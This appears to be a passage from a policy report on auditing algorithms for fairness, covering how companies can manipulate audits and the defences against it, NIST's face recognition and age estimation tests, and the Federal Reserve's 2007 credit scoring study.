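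Both methods slow the wear but don't stop it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST keeps the data secret, but this also only slows the wear, because companies can still learn about the data from their scores. An agency therefore has to replace the people in its set from time to time. If it replaces them all at once, it can't tell whether a company's result changed because of the model or because of the new people, unless it runs each company's original and latest versions on both the old and new sets. For example, if the original has a gap of 8 points on both sets, and the latest has a gap of 4 on the old set and 8 on the new, the company has improved only on the old set, provided the margins of error are small enough to tell these gaps apart.

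## What a passed test guarantees when the company knows it is being tested

The margins of error in the previous section assume that a company gives the agency the same answers it gives its customers, and that it keeps using the model that passed. But companies usually know when an audit is under way, because regulators generally have to give notice, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out. A company could therefore answer the agency differently from its customers, or pass honestly and then switch to another model. Researchers call this kind of manipulation "fairwashing", which, unlike accidental overfitting to a test set, is deliberate.

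### Meta and the Japanese regulators' searches

A case from Japan suggests that the concern is practical, although it involved scam advertisements, not fairness. Carrier Management (2025) carried a Reuters investigation of the case, based on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging its efforts against scams by searching the Ad Library, its public database of advertisements. It feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Staff identified the search terms that people in Japan were using, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and in the last four days they found none. Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in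 other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

A Meta spokesperson replied that this was not misleading, since the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, and Meta did not give the regulators false answers. But it concentrated its corrections on the cases regulators were likely to check, so their searches no longer gave a fair sample of what users saw. In the wider dispute over scam advertisements, the European Commission made a preliminary finding in December 2026 that Meta's handling of them breaches EU law, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

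### How much a company could change after passing

In August 2026, Verma and colleagues calculated how far a company could go if it behaved well only towards the people in a fairness audit. In their model, the company may deploy any model it likes after the audit, as long as the new model gives the audited people the same answers as before. They prove that the company can always raise the demographic parity gap by at least

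(N − B) ÷ s_max

or by zero, if B is larger than N. The symbols are:

- B, the number of people the agency audits.
- N, the number of people whose answers the company could reverse to widen the gap. These are the people in the favoured group whom the model refused, plus the people in the other group whom it selected.
- s_max, the number of people in the larger of the two groups.

Suppose each group has 5,000 people, and the model selects 60% of the favoured group and 40% of the other. It refuses 2,000 people in the favoured group and selects 2,000 in the other, so N is 4,000. If the agency audits 1,000 people, the company can raise the gap by (4,000 − 1,000) ÷ 5,000, or 60 points. After passing the audit with a gap of 20 points, it could deploy a model with a gap of 80 points.

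Even this assumes that all 1,000 people the agency chose were among the 4,000 whose answers the company would want to reverse. A random draw of 1,000 would include only about 400 of those 4,000, and the gap could then reach 92 points. To rule out any increase in the gap, the agency would have to audit all 4,000. In a national market with five million people in each group and the same selection rates, an ordinary audit of 1,000 people lowers the largest possible increase only from 80 points to 79.98.

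These figures describe the worst case, in which the company can choose its answer for each person independently and wants the gap to be as large as possible. The first assumption has some basis, since very large models can memorise arbitrary answers. But a simpler model cannot change its answers for some people without also changing them for similar people whom the agency has tested, and companies generally want profitable decisions rather than unfair ones for their own sake.

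Verma and colleagues simulated audits of two less flexible kinds of model to see how much this matters: logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a fixed weight, and a small neural network. For each audit set, they searched for the most biased model that still gave the audited answers. The increase in the gap stayed below the theoretical figure throughout. On the COMPAS reoffending data, once the auditor had tested about 50 people, a logistic regression model could be made only slightly more biased without changing its audited answers. The formula therefore describes what a finite test cannot rule out, but it is a poor forecast of what a typical company would do.

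A model's flexibility also determines whether an agency gains anything by choosing its cases cleverly. The active methods in the previous section save queries by using what the auditor knows about the model's family. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that this advantage disappears when the model can fit any set of answers, because one person's answer then reveals nothing about another's. After the audit, the parity gaps that remain possible cover a range of width

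2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited)

Before the audit, the range is 200 points wide, because the gap can lie anywhere from 100 points in favour of one group to 100 points in favour of the other. Auditing 500 of the 5,000 people in each group narrows it to 180 points, whichever 500 the agency picks. Well-chosen cases can shift the range, as in the example above, where they lowered the top from 92 points to 80. But they lower the bottom by the same amount, so the agency is as uncertain as it would be after a random draw.

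In simulations where the auditor tested a tenth of each data set, linear models left little room for change on the two larger data sets. More flexible models built from decision trees allowed almost the whole range on two of the three. On the smallest, with 395 students, even simple models could fit nearly any answers. An agency that audits large neural networks therefore can't rely on its choice of test cases for protection. It needs to check the company's answers or hold the company to the model it submitted.

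### Secret checking cases

A company that answers the agency dishonestly may need to change only a few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the minimum number is the part of the gap between two groups that the company wants to hide, multiplied by the number of people in the smaller group. In a test of 400 people divided equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of the gap.

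The agency can look for such changes by including some cases for which it already knows the deployed model's answer, perhaps because someone submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company's answer to any of these cases has changed, the agency has caught it. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of cases in the audit, m is the number of answers the company changes, and k is the number of checking cases. The last symbol, q, is the chance that a checking case looks ordinary to the company, which otherwise would know to leave it alone.

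In one simulation by Godinot and colleagues, an auditor tests 1,389 people (n) from the COMPAS data, and the model has a gap of 16.4 points between racial groups. The company hides half of the gap by changing 39 answers (m). If q is 0.8, qm/n is 0.0225, and the chance of catching the company with 50 checking cases is 1 − 0.9775^50, or 68%. With five checking cases the chance would be 11%, and reaching 95% would take about 130 cases.

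A larger audit set does not help the agency detect altered answers, because the company has to change the same share of its answers. With two groups of equal size, hiding five percentage points of the gap between them means changing 2.5% of the answers, whether the set has 400 people or 40,000. Either way, the agency needs about 150 checking cases for a 95% chance of detecting the changes.

This defence requires the company only to answer the queries. The main burden is collecting the known answers, which the agency must do separately for each provider because each has a different model. For ten providers, it would need about 1,500 known answers in total. The agency also has to trust its staff to keep the checking cases secret, and it has to keep the known answers current. A routine update can change an answer, and a language model may answer the same case differently on two runs, so one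 mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove deceit.

### What the auditor already knows about the right answers

An agency that has no answers from the deployed model may still know the right answers for some cases. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the agency collect such cases and set a limit on how many mistakes a competent, honest model could plausibly make on them. Changing answers to make a model look fair often introduces mistakes, so if a company passes the fairness test but exceeds the limit, the agency has grounds to suspect that it changed its answers.

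The auditor must keep its standard private. The researchers prove that a company that knows the standard can always find a set of answers that looks both fair and plausible. The method therefore gives no protection to an agency that relies on a public data set for its standard.

Secrecy alone is often not enough, because competent models differ in accuracy. Suppose honest hiring models make mistakes on 15% to 25% of applicants. If the groups are again equal in size, a company whose model is wrong about 18% of applicants could hide seven points of its gap by changing 3.5% of its answers. Its error rate would rise to 21.5% at most, which is still within the range for honest models.

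In simulations on US employment records and photographs of celebrities, the company could use manipulated models to conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points. The researchers then set a limit based on the accuracy of the best model they could train, and tested between 100 and 5,000 cases. When the task was to recognise a smile, the gap the company could hide shrank towards zero as the number of cases grew. This task is easy, so honest models perform alike and the auditor can set a tight limit. In the other three experiments, the company could still hide part of its gap however many cases the auditor used.

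According to the theory, the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation if the right answers show no gap between the groups. In that case, moving a biased model's answers towards equality also moves them closer to the truth, so the dishonest answers contain fewer mistakes than the honest ones would.

Again, the company only has to answer. The expense is the labelled data, which may be prohibitive for lending and hiring because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done. The method seems better suited to face or speech recognition, where an agency can establish the right answer for everyone.

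### Comparing official answers with those ordinary users get

Companies sometimes provide a special interface for auditors. An agency that sees only this interface cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, according to a proof by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. Their remedy is to add a second source of answers that the company does not control:

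1. The auditor submits its cases through the official interface and measures fairness.
2. It collects a smaller number of answers from the service that ordinary users see.
3. It matches the two sets of answers. The match is often imperfect. If the public service shows people's names but not their sex, for example, the auditor has to guess sex from the name.
4. It counts the mismatches and compares them with the number that wrong guesses alone would produce.

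In a simulation on US census records, guesses from names were right 94.2% of the time. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries as cross-checks and detected the manipulation in 70% of trials. Wrong guesses alone would cause about seven mismatches, so an auditor who wants to accuse fewer than one in twenty honest companies would need at least 13 mismatches before raising an alarm.

The expected number of mismatches must come from a census, a survey or some other independent source. The researchers prove that if a company can influence that number, the company can make it high enough to hide its changes, and detection becomes impossible.

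Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also recommend separate verdicts on fairness and consistency, since discriminating and concealing discrimination may call for different legal responses. They cite discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. A mismatch alone does not show that a company meant to deceive, since faulty software can also cause one.

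If anyone can use a service, an auditor can make this comparison cheaply and without the provider's help, as long as the provider cannot recognise the auditor's accounts. The comparison is harder for hiring and credit models because the public has no direct access to them. The second source would have to be the deployers' own records, so the agency would need employers or banks to cooperate.

### Hiding the audited people in a larger pool

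The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues proposes a protocol that prevents the company from knowing which people count towards the result:

1. The agency and the provider agree on a large pool of people who resemble those the model serves.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole pool and stores the answers. It sends the agency a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which reveals nothing about the answers but would expose any later change.
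3. The agency secretly picks people from the pool at random, along with some checking cases. It fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a technique that returns an entry from a database without letting the database's owner learn which entry it was.
4. The agency computes the parity gap for the people it picked and looks for changed answers among the checking cases.

The agency sees only the answers it fetches, so the provider discloses no more than it would in an ordinary audit. To compare several companies, the agency could fetch every provider's answers for the same hidden people, which would keep the advantages of a common audit set.

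A dishonest company now has to make the whole pool look fair, by a large enough margin to pass even with an unlucky draw. Godinot and colleagues simulated companies that wanted an 80% chance of passing an audit whose limit was half of their true gap. The table shows how often they would be caught using 50 checking cases.

| Data and groups compared | True gap (points) | Caught when the company knows the audit set | Caught when the set is hidden in a pool |
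|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 16.4 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, by sex | 14.8 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit default, by sex | 2.8 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate-speech result is poor because the gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the pool. The company needs to change very few answers, and hiding the audit set barely helps.

The other improvements may be overstated. The chance of catching a company depends on the share of answers it changes, which does not grow with the size of the pool. The improvements come entirely from the safety margin, which the researchers calculate from a very cautious inequality. In every row of the table, the margin is so wide that the company removes its entire gap from the pool. With an ordinary normal approximation, the margin in the first row would be under two points, and the company would change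 about 94 of its 2,778 answers instead of 156. The agency's chance of catching it would then fall from 90% to about 75%, only slightly better than the 68% for a set the company knows.

The protocol takes little computing time. Fetching one answer took about 0.03 seconds from a 128-megabyte database and under four seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The provider can leave its model unchanged but must process the whole pool and run the retrieval software, so the agency needs either the provider's consent or the legal power to impose the protocol. The agency does not have to trust the provider to ignore which people are being checked, but the provider still knows who is in the pool and could treat all of them differently from its customers. The agency therefore also needs checking cases or a comparison with the public service.

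### Proving that the tested and deployed models match

With the defences so far, an agency can only hope to catch a company that substitutes one model for another. Cryptography could, in principle, rule out an undetected substitution. The main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An audit could use it as follows:

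1. The provider gives the agency a cryptographic fingerprint that fits only one model and discloses nothing about how the model works.
2. The agency then draws its people at random and submits them. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the fingerprinted model produced it.
3. Once the model is in use, the provider attaches the same kind of proof to its decisions about real people.
4. Deployers or the agency check these proofs against the original fingerprint.

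The order of the first two steps matters because a provider that knows the people before it fixes the model can fit the model to them. Once the model is fixed, the provider can no longer change the model's answers for people outside the test. Fixing it first therefore makes the 60-point increase in the earlier example impossible, and the ordinary margins of error apply again, however flexible the model is.

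Researchers have built parts of such a system. Godinot and colleagues list proofs that a company trained a decision tree fairly, audits that reveal neither the model nor the data, and certificates that a model is fair on the data it receives once in use. The certificates would be especially valuable because they do not depend on the audit set resembling real applicants. But all of these methods need the provider's participation and can require a lot of extra computation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) describe such techniques as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted.

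Even a perfect proof covers only the model. An employer can still apply a different threshold or overrule the output. A provider could also make some decisions with another model and attach no proof, so deployers would have to reject any decision without one.

Secure hardware can certify which program a computer is running, but the agency then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Encrypted inference lets a company run its model on cases it cannot read, so the company cannot single out the audited people and the audit does not need an agreed pool. However, it is slow and often requires changes to the model.

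A simpler alternative is for the agency to keep a sealed copy of the model it tested. It could later obtain a random sample of real decisions from employers or banks, run the same inputs through its copy, and compare the results. If 300 decisions all match, the agency can be 95% confident that the deployed system differs from the copy in fewer than 1% of cases. With two groups of equal size, differences that rare can move the parity gap by no more than two percentage points. The check works only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the deployers have kept complete records, and the provider has no say in which decisions the agency checks. The provider also has to trust the agency to keep the copy safe.

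## Government laboratory tests: face recognition at NIST

The US standards agency NIST runs rival companies' face recognition software on the same photographs, which the companies cannot see, and publishes the results under each company's name. This is the most complete working example of a government agency using a common audit set. Face recognition suits the method because the agency's records usually show whose face is in each photograph, so it can check the software's answers.

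Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. A false match (a false positive) occurs when the system matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match (a false negative) occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity, for instance when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many identification searches for a face in a database, called a gallery. On a phone, a false non-match is a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes, while a false match lets in an intruder. In a search for passport fraud, a false match can lead to an innocent person's detention.

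### How the evaluation works

Companies and universities submit their software voluntarily. In the main face recognition tests, NIST accepts one submission from each participant every four months. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the tests as free, open to developers worldwide and "black box", meaning that NIST can only give the software inputs and see its outputs. NIST keeps the test photographs private. The tests measure performance, but they do not certify products or determine what the government buys.

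NIST can't apply one threshold to every algorithm, because developers choose their own scales. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* mentions some scores that run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. Instead, the agency sets each verification algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate. In the tables that compare groups' false matches, this rate is 0.00003, or about one comparison in 33,000, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. This stops a company from looking good at recognising people merely because its software uses a looser threshold.

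Every group then faces the same threshold, as in most real systems, which usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph. Some academic studies set a separate threshold for each group. If a researcher sets each one to give one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the groups' false match rates will be equal, no matter how much they would differ in real use. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) includes results with separate thresholds for comparison with older work, but calls them overly optimistic about fairness and discourages their use. According to the paper, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends one threshold for everyone.

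For the false match tables, NIST compares portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Such pairs are much harder to tell apart than random pairs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, cite a study by the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people by age, sex and race gave a false positive rate about 100 times higher than random pairing.

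Measuring errors this rare requires many comparisons. One photograph each of 3,000 people gives about 4.5 million pairs, enough for roughly 135 false matches at a rate of 0.00003. Because pairs that share a face are not independent, the margin of error is wider than it would be for 135 independent errors. An agency still gets far more information per person from face comparisons than it would from hiring or lending records.

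### The 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

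False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. The rates on the good-quality application photographs were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. False negative rates differed less, usually by a factor of less than three.

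Results varied so much between companies that the researchers declined to average across algorithms, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, which suggests that the faces in a company's training data matter. Some one-to-many algorithms, including Idemia's, showed no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. A buyer could therefore avoid large gaps by choosing a different supplier.

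An audit's results can depend heavily on the photographs used. Black people had the lowest false negative rates in the mugshots, but in the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The researchers link the reversal to image quality, since police had taken the mugshots with a standard set-up designed to work for all races, while border officers work quickly and in poor conditions. But they did not test causes, and they note that the time between two photographs of the same person may also have affected the mugshot results.

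The report also corrected a common confusion between recognising who someone is and guessing their sex. Well-known studies such as *Gender Shades* had found poor accuracy on Black women in software that guesses sex.

### Results in 2026

Face recognition has improved a great deal since then. For his 2026 talk, Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, and current algorithms could find it from a photograph taken in full profile. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that companies' accuracy is also converging. An open test on hidden data lets an unknown company prove itself against established ones. In September, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose to the top of the one-to-many rankings, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s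 multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026).

The gaps between groups have lasted longer. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) covers the September results for verification. Grother's talk gives false match rates for the algorithm innovatrics_011 on men aged 20 to 35. With the threshold set to produce the usual overall rate of one in 33,000, it falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men from Eastern Europe and one in 1,550 pairs from West Africa. When one man came from Poland and the other from Ghana, the rate was no more than about one in a million. A customer who reads only the overall rate would greatly underestimate the risk that the software confuses two young West African men.

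### Searching a gallery

In a one-to-many search, the number of false alarms also depends on who is in the gallery. The gallery that NIST uses to compare groups has about 350,000 men and women born in four regions. The largest group is 94,115 East Asian women and the smallest is 10,675 West African women.

Suppose that an algorithm compares the searched face with each person in turn, and that it only ever confuses people within the same group. The chance of at least one false match is then

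1 − (1 − false match rate)^n

where n is the number of people in the gallery from that group. With a false match rate of one in a million for everyone, 1.1% of searches for West African women who are not in the gallery would produce a false alarm, against 9.0% for East Asian women. The algorithm distinguishes the members of both groups equally well, but East Asian women have more people to be confused with. (Some algorithms search in other ways, so the formula does not fit all of them.)

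In one NIST example, an algorithm produced about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for European women. The gallery has only 3.4 times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, so its make-up explains little of this difference. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of European women, and the gallery's make-up might explain all of the differences. NIST warns that these figures are useful for comparing algorithms on this gallery but do not predict results on others. The same software would produce different gaps for a police force or airport with a different gallery.

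### Reducing many groups to one number

NIST's verification tables cover 50 groups: five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. To let readers compare algorithms at a glance, NIST reduces each algorithm's results to several summary measures, including:

worst-to-best ratio = highest group rate ÷ lowest group rate

ratio to the mean = highest group rate ÷ mean of all group rates

Gini coefficient = average difference between two groups ÷ (2 × mean of all group rates)

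NIST calculates the second measure twice, once with the ordinary (arithmetic) mean and once with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n rates. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 here when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors. The ISO standard requires the Gini coefficient and the ratio to the geometric mean, according to NIST's explanation of its leaderboard.

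These measures can rank the same two algorithms differently. Grother's charts include false match rates for innovatrics_011 and another algorithm, mt_003, for men aged 20 to 35 from China, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Poland. The formulas give the following results for these six groups.

| | innovatrics_011 | mt_003 | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group rate | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 76,000 | mt_003 |
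| Highest group rate | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 3,500 | mt_003 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 10.7 | 21.4 | innovatrics_011 |
| Ratio to arithmetic mean | 1.52 | 1.46 | mt_003 |
| Ratio to geometric mean | 1.88 | 2.02 | innovatrics_011 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.28 | 0.30 | innovatrics_011 |

The last three rows are close, but the worst-to-best ratio makes mt_003 look twice as unequal because that algorithm does exceptionally well on its best group. Its worst group has fewer false matches than innovatrics_011's worst group, so someone worried about being mistaken for a stranger might well prefer mt_003. A company could improve its ratio by making more mistakes on the group for which its algorithm is currently most accurate.

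A measure based on the mean has a different weakness. It can make an algorithm look fairer when more groups have high error rates, because those errors raise the mean and the worst group stands out less. Suppose Company A has one false match per 100,000 comparisons in each of four groups and ten in a fifth, while Company B has one in a single group and ten in each of the other four. Both have a worst-to-best ratio of 10. But the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean is 6.3 for Company A and 1.6 for Company B, and the Gini coefficients are 0.64 and 0.22. Company B looks much fairer on both measures, although it has a high error rate in four groups out of five.

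The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of measure. Grother's chart for mt_003 also splits people from the same six countries by sex and into five age bands, making 60 groups. The lowest rate is still one in 76,000, but the highest is now about one in 150, among women over 65 from one of the countries, so the worst-to-best ratio rises from 21 to about 500.

Other proposed measures combine false matches and false non-matches. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) traces their history, starting with the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which uses the largest difference between groups in each type of error. As with selection rates, the difference can be small even when the ratio is large. If one group's false match rate is 0.001% and another's is 0.1%, the second rate is 100 times as high, but the difference is only about a tenth of a percentage point. False non-match rates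 of 1% and 2% differ by ten times as much, though one is only double the other. Ratios avoid this problem, but they become infinite if the best group has no errors.

In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, researchers from Homeland Security and the Maryland Test Facility (2022) compared an American and a European proposal for measuring fairness, using the error rates of 126 algorithms by race and gender. They set out criteria for an interpretable measure and published the error rates so that others could test their own measures. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, a related measure that uses the Gini coefficients of both error rates met such criteria better than its predecessors.

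### What this means for certification

A reader of a public table can weigh several measures, but a certifier has to pass or fail each algorithm. With a limit of 20 on the worst-to-best ratio, innovatrics_011 would pass on the six groups above and mt_003 would fail. With a limit of 1.5 on the ratio to the arithmetic mean, the results would be reversed.

Research in 2026 suggests that fairness measures often conflict. *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, from the product-testing company Fime, compared 19 fairness measures under varied conditions and found that they can lead to different conclusions and that the right one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports from the same research that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. *Measures of classification bias derived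 from sample size analysis* (2026) ranked five face recognition algorithms by three measures of bias and also got different orders. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond base metric*, argue that auditors often overlook the choice of how to combine many subgroup results into one score.

A certifier also has to decide how large a difference between groups is tolerable. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had ever formally specified this for any biometric application. According to *Position* (2026), NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines for federal systems now set a limit, allowing no group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than that of the overall population. The final guidelines include this limit even though they dropped the earlier drafts' mentions of equity, a change Route Fifty reported in *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts*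 (2025).

A 25% limit is strict compared with the differences in the false match tables. In the six-country example, the worst group's false match rate is 46% above the six-group average for mt_003 and 52% above it for innovatrics_011. Both algorithms would fail if an agency applied the limit to these rates and used that average as the overall rate. The same limit would be easier to meet for false non-matches, where the differences are much smaller.

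### Age estimation

NIST also tests software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, which websites can use to keep children away from adult material. The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years between the estimated age and the true age. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* describes a ranking from 2024 that averages 26 such errors, one for each combination of two sexes and 13 ages. Idemia came first, with an error of 2.8 years on application photographs and 2.4 on mugshots. NIST also compared men and women from six regions of birth.

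The best algorithm depends on the intended use. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that the rankings change with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age threshold. An average over 13 ages weights pensioners and teenagers equally, but a shop that sells alcohol mostly needs accurate estimates for people near the legal age.

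NIST publishes many tables, so a company has many chances to find one that it leads. After the January 2026 results, Yoti cited its algorithm's error of 1.71 years on white men aged 18 to 30 at a particular image resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms fresh focus on interocular distance*. Regula led the ranking across regions. A buyer who serves the general public would learn more from that ranking.

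Some systems reduce the risk of admitting minors by asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. In May 2025 Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate in NIST's version of this test, at 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, so a rival at 2.2% might be just as good. The article also reports that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

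### From the laboratory to a shop or police station

NIST's design is best suited to comparing companies, because no provider can blame a bad result on its customers or their cameras. But it doesn't measure how those customers and cameras affect people once the software is in use.

Three of the four image collections in the 2019 study complied well with photographic standards, and no images came from the internet or video surveillance. Poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother's 2026 talk shows that images of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high similarity scores between different people, and that false matches become more common as a face turns away from the camera. A shop with badly placed cameras may therefore get many more false matches than NIST found with its portraits.

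Deployers can't rely on image-quality scores alone to screen out the problem. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that in tests by NIST, Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, a poor score did not always predict a failed match. A system that rejects every low-scoring photograph would turn away some people it could have recognised. If one group's photographs tend to score lower, that group would be turned away more often, and a test of matching alone does not measure this gap.

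Thresholds differ too. *Position* lists a maximum false match rate of one in 10,000 for most US government identity checks and one in 2,000 for the EU's border system, both looser than the one in 33,000 in NIST's false match tables. The gaps between groups may change in size with the threshold. Police investigations may use no threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even if the right person is not in the gallery. NIST's false positive rates are irrelevant to such searches, and the outcome depends on the officer who reviews the candidates. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at this task and that their accuracy varies with their own race and sex and those of the person in the photograph, but their study did not cover human review.

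The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face recognition matches by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. Its staff confronted customers because of false matches, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and searched an 11-year-old girl. A NIST ranking could have helped the police or Rite Aid choose better software, but they could not have used it to predict how their own cameras, galleries and staff would perform. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test the algorithm they use on their own images.

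NIST's records also limit which groups it can compare. Country of birth gives little information about differences between ethnic groups within Nigeria, for example, or about Black and Asian people born in the United States. In its separate test of iris recognition, NIST reports results by race only for white and Black people because its samples of other races are too small.

Because submission is voluntary, a company that expects a poor result can stay away, and one that takes part may submit a prototype that it does not sell. Good results are valuable advertising, which helps explain why so many companies take part. In August 2026, for example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) presented its top performance in the one-to-many test as proof of its leadership. But this gives companies the most reason to improve whatever the headline ranking measures. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019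 that a developer's main incentive was to reduce false negatives overall, and said they planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates.

In October 2026, NIST began requiring new entrants to the one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy in verification (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). The agency thus avoids running large searches with weak software. The one-to-many tables will also contain fewer of the worst new algorithms, although their developers can still sell them.

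## Financial regulators' studies that scored the same people with several models

NIST can grade a face recognition test immediately, but a lender finds out whether a borrower repays only months or years after making the loan. Financial regulators have therefore worked from old records. They take people's files from a past date, collect the scores that different models gave those people, and look up what happened next. Such a study can cover hundreds of thousands of people without asking them to do anything. But credit and insurance files usually leave out race, and the regulator may have to rely on companies for the records.

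### The Federal Reserve's sample

In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of whether credit scoring disadvantages minorities and other protected groups. The Federal Reserve did the part on lending. Its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) uses the credit records of 301,536 people, a random national sample from TransUnion, one of the three big US credit-reporting agencies. The Federal Reserve already had the sample for other purposes, so TransUnion had no reason to pick records that would make its score look good.

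The study worked as follows:

1. TransUnion supplied each person's file as of June 2003, without names, together with two commercial scores. One was its own TransRisk score and the other was VantageScore, which the three agencies had developed jointly.
2. The bank's staff built a third model from the same records, using 19 of the 312 available variables.
3. TransUnion sent the people's names and Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration, which passed their race, sex and date of birth to the central bank. The administration never saw the credit files, TransUnion never saw the race data, and the bank never saw the names.
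4. TransUnion supplied the files again as of December 2004, which showed who had fallen behind on their debts.
5. The staff converted each score into a rank from 1 to 100, so that 50 is the median on all three.

The last step makes scores on different scales comparable, as NIST's common false match rate does for face recognition.

The main comparison covers the 232,467 people who had both commercial scores. Black people, young people and residents of poorer areas were less likely to have both. The results therefore provide little information about people whom a model cannot score, although lacking a score can also prevent someone from getting a loan.

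### How the three models compared

The table gives average scores and a simple example, calculated from the published distributions, of a lender refusing the lowest-scoring fifth of people.

| | TransRisk | VantageScore | Federal Reserve's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, white people | 54.0 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| Average score, Black people | 25.6 | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| Gap | 28.4 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
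| White people accepted | 83.7% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| Black people accepted | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Black rate ÷ white rate | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Average score, people under 30 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 33.2 |

The racial gap is large and almost identical in all three models. With this many people, the margin of error on each gap is only about 0.3 points. A lender could not avoid the gap by choosing a different one of these three scores, whereas a buyer of face recognition could often avoid a large gap by changing supplier. This is probably because all three models use the same kind of credit records, in which the variables overlap heavily. When the Federal Reserve removed variables from its own model one at a time, most groups' average scores moved by a point or less.

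The models differ on age because they predict different things. TransRisk estimates the chance that at least one of a person's existing accounts will go bad, while VantageScore estimates the chance that a randomly chosen account will. Suppose every account has a 5% chance of going bad, independently of the others. Someone with two accounts then has about a 10% chance that at least one goes bad, and someone with ten has about a 40% chance. The person with two accounts is therefore much less risky by TransRisk's measure, but both have the same 5% risk by VantageScore's. Young people tend to have few accounts, so they rank lower on VantageScore than on TransRisk.

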